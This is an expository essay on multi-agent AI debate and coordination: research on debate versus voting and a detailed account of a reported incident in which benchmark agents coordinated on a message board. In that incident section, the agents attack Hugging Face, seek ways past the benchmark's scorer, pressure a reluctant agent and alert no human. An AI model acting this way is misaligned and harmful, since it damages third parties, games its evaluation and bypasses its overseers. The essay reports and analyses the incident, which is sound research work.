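In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proposed a simple model of debate. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer at random in proportion to its weights. It then adds one to an answer's weight each time it hears that answer. Suppose five agents all start with a probability of 0.6 on the right answer. On average, 60% of the answers they hear are right, so although the agents move towards each other, their average probability is still expected to be 0.6 after any number of rounds.

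A vote does better. If there are two possible answers and the five agents answer independently, a majority is right 68% of the time. In tests with five instances of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72% for a single instance, 77% for a vote without debate, and at most 74% for debate followed by a vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%.

Agents in this model count answers and ignore arguments. Perfect Bayesians would give the truth a higher probability, on average, as they learned more. The model therefore shows only that debate won't help if agents treat each answer as one more vote, regardless of who gives it or why.

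Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested whether the arguments themselves help. Five instances of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each instance then answered those questions again under three separate conditions: with no new information, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

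The instances changed 37% of their answers when given no new information. In cases where an instance had kept its answer without new information, it switched to another instance's answer 29% of the time after seeing only the answers. Of these switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Reading the reasoning persuaded instances to switch in a further 487 cases. Slightly more of these switches were from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146). Individual accuracy on the disputed questions still rose, from 42% after reconsidering alone to 46% after reading the reasoning. But reading the reasoning corrected the group's answer to 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, so a majority vote across all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time either way. The version with reasoning used 57% more text.

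In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the four other answers were right.

| Right answers among the four others | Accuracy after seeing them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

An instance usually ended up right when most of the others were right, and one correct answer among three wrong ones seldom won out. *SLMJury* (2026) reports similar harm among three instances of Qwen3-4B. When they disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed a correct instance in 35 to 40% of cases, and debate slightly lowered their overall accuracy.

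Debate could lead towards the truth if right answers had more influence than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that this happens in Choi and colleagues' model if agents state their confidence and are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports gains from training models to judge the arguments they read. Encouraging the instances to agree or to argue may accomplish little. When Qian told newer models to look for common ground, they strongly agreed with 71 to 96% of the messages they answered, compared with 10 to 19% when he told them to be hostile. Their chosen answers rarely changed, whatever the tone.

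Instances have more to gain from talking when they know different things. Anthropic tested this with the hidden profile task described earlier. Groups of four instances chose between two options, such as two job candidates, and the facts known to all four favoured the worse option.

An instance that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other Claude models did so in only 17 to 36%. Those groups did worse than chance because they tended to settle on the option that their shared facts supported. Their private facts would have changed the decision, but the instances either didn't mention them or didn't press them once the group seemed to agree.

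## What deployed groups of AI agents have done

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what each instance knew and what counted as success. Records from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret, but some cover much larger groups that worked together for days. One of the most detailed describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating found each other, joined forces and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not offering these agents as a product, but they acted on real systems.

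OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a program with a specified security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that the flag can't be obtained this way in 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks found a place where they could leave each other messages. On the evening of 8 July, one asked for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

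The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Each agent had its own task, so their goals weren't strictly identical. But the agents with impossible tasks shared the goal of finding a general way to pass without using the intended flaw, and a method that worked for one would probably work for the rest.

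### A false belief that nobody could test

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out their flags without using the flaws, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag another way. Their instructions also said that other approaches would fail. Their inference was reasonable, but OpenAI ran no such check.

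The belief spread along with the group's real discoveries. PHASEONE10841, the agent that posted the first message, later gave its notes to PHASEONE[big], a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. It told the newcomer that the group could produce flags but that the scorer was strict about where they came from. Agents used the word "poisoned" for those that had already seen their flags, and sometimes warned new arrivals not to look at theirs.

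From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the group's activity went into getting around this imaginary check. The attack was part of the same effort. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it judged that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it.

The agents couldn't correct the mistake by pooling their evidence, because none of them had any evidence against it. A thousand agents that have read the same paper know little more about the scorer than one does. An agent could test a flag by submitting it, but agents stopped running once they submitted, so none could report back. Some tried to leave behind programs that would send the others information about the scorer. One of these programs revealed part of the command that started it, but Wijk and colleagues describe none that showed whether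 a flag had passed. The agent that first proposed the idea removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed what the others might learn.

The false belief also made it seem that some agents had nothing to lose by sacrificing their tasks. Several of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or had little budget left. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A seems to have given in, although a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting its flag.

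The group did better on questions that its members could answer by observation. The software environments in which the agents ran sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, and the agents wanted to know why. One agent volunteered to try to cause a restart and never came back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. An early theory was that the restarts were caused by a lack of memory, but it lost support when agents soon reported restarts without any shortage. Another agent announced that restarts came at regular intervals and predicted the next one, but the prediction was wrong and others quickly said so.

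Even here, errors could affect the group before anyone corrected them. A later agent saw two large waves of restarts and expected a third after the same interval. It persuaded several others to hurry their plans, but no wave came at that time. The agents at least had independent evidence about these theories, because each could see what happened to its own environment.

### From duplicated effort to assigned work

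PHASEONE[big] soon wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". It began assigning work to particular agents, which often passed parts of it on to others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. It had a large budget and its predecessor's notes, and the others mostly followed its instructions although nobody had appointed it. Other agents took over as the main coordinators once the attack began.

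PHASEONE[big] could also drop an idea that didn't work out. It hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the agents' tasks, though it thought this unlikely, and assigned agents to check. They found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest in the attack.

The agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. But this similarity didn't give them shared conventions. When the board became crowded, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Within minutes it tried to leave a message in another agent's mailbox, but that agent hadn't created one. The idea spread over the following hours as agents saw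 other mailboxes and copied them.

It is hard to say how much this coordination achieved. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time, but acknowledge that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal. By 13 July the group still had no general way past the scorer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that sharing discoveries let agents carry out attacks that might otherwise have failed. It expects coordination to help more in real attacks than it did in Anthropic's controlled search for security flaws.

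### Disputes over shared work

Agents that used the same files and equipment could easily undo each other's work, so the group developed rules. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared item. Agents could use HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to ask them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal.

In one case, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a spare copy, but wasn't sure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. D recalled that another agent had once waited a set time before stepping in, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and agreed not to make changes of its own.

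The same procedure worked badly when an agent rushed it. One agent proposed a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as permission. Suppose an agent that would have objected checks the board once every ten minutes. It has about a 7% chance of checking during a given 40 seconds, so 93% of the time it would be silent despite its objection, and the silence is almost no evidence of consent.

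Agents could also ignore a HOLD or fail to see it. One agent posted a HOLD and later found that someone had since overwritten its shared files. It concluded that whoever did it was reckless or malicious, and decided to restore its version and issue a veto. But an agent that had missed the HOLD would have done the same damage. Anthropic's agents with conflicting orders were just as quick to assume bad intent.

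On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. The group responded by adopting digital signatures, which let a reader check that messages come from the same sender. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had set up signatures and sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

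### Refusing to join

Agents also disagreed about whether to take part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined, some only briefly. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. At least one agent concluded that another agent was probably behind what it was seeing, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

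Different evidence may not explain why one agent refused to join the attack, because many of the agents that joined also recognised that it was wrong or unauthorised. If they agreed with the refusing agent about the facts, they ranked the outcomes differently. But they may have disagreed about how useful the attack would be, which is a difference in belief. The refusing agent's reasoning doesn't show which explanation is right.

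Even agents that were taking part could successfully object to particular actions. One agent found that it could send email from a compromised account and asked the group whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. The veto came under the name of the agent that had found the original way into Hugging Face. No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it, and some of those treated the message board as the proper authority to tell.

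### How far to trust the record

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so two agents picked at random had roughly a 90% chance of sharing weights. The incident is good evidence about groups made mostly of copies, but a disagreement between two particular agents could have arisen because they ran on different models. Being copies may also not be why the agents were willing to cooperate, since a researcher told the investigators that they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

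The sample is also selective. It includes only agents that found the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to look for help. The record contains a little over 90% of what they did on the board, and some also communicated elsewhere. Many stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, so we can't tell how the group would have developed.

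Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for people to read in full, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and the investigators checked what they could. The investigators warn that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. I would put more weight on the message counts and on specific exchanges, such as the one between B and D, than on general descriptions of how well the group worked together.

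### What engineers report about parallel agents

Engineers who build systems of parallel agents have described more ordinary failures. Their companies sell AI models or programming tools, and the engineers chose which projects to write about. None of the accounts below includes a controlled comparison, so they are best read as case reports.

Yan (2025) wrote *Don't Build Multi-Agents* for Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin. He gave a hypothetical example in which two agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. If they see only their own instructions, the first might draw scenery from a different game. Giving both the whole task and all the earlier work corrects that misunderstanding, but they may still choose clashing visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing now. Yan blamed "conflicting assumptions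 not prescribed upfront". Neither agent need be wrong about anything, since each made a reasonable choice that the instructions left open, and the choices don't match. He recommended using a single agent by default.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having sixteen agents at Anthropic write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. An agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder. The agents had no leader and no other channel set up for communication. Their changes often clashed, but they could usually resolve the conflicts.

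The agents each took the next obvious problem, which worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling Linux, a single huge program, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Anthropic has suggested elsewhere that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for a group, and always taking the next obvious problem is one such quirk.

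Carlini got the agents working on different bugs by using an existing compiler for most of Linux and the agents' compiler for a random selection of files. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, a problem like that of the two coins, so the agents still had to search for faulty combinations.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, also began with agents of equal rank that claimed tasks. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. Changing how they claimed tasks removed the waiting, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. So Cursor had some agents plan and others carry out the plans. Fortune (2026) reported that the resulting system coordinated hundreds of agents, including some that acted as judges. PHASEONE[big] had taken on a planner's role that no one designed.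 Having a leader doesn't always help, though, since naming a chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

By April 2026, Cognition was selling a version of Devin that could manage other copies of itself. Yan (2026) had partly changed his mind in *Multi-Agents*. He thought several agents could work well together as long as only one made changes at a time, but he still considered loosely organised swarms mostly a distraction. He pointed out that the best-known successes, including Carlini's compiler and a web browser built by Cursor's agents, had goals that were easy to check, unlike most real software.

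Managing copies took more work than Cognition expected. A manager tended to assume, wrongly, that the copies it had started knew what it knew. Copies also didn't share discoveries with one another unless Cognition had set them up to do so. Anna and Ben would have the same problems if each assumed that the other had already heard about the glove and the signal.

Cognition has a second copy of the agent review each set of code changes, and found that this works best when the reviewer hasn't seen any of the first copy's context. The reviewer finds two bugs per set on average, about 58% of them severe. Only one copy has to notice a bug, so it helps if they don't overlook the same ones. Yan's explanation is that a reviewer that hasn't read the user's instructions is freer to question them, and that models reason better when their context is short. If the second reason accounts for most of the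 benefit, the reviewer succeeds mainly because it has less to read, rather than because it views the code differently.
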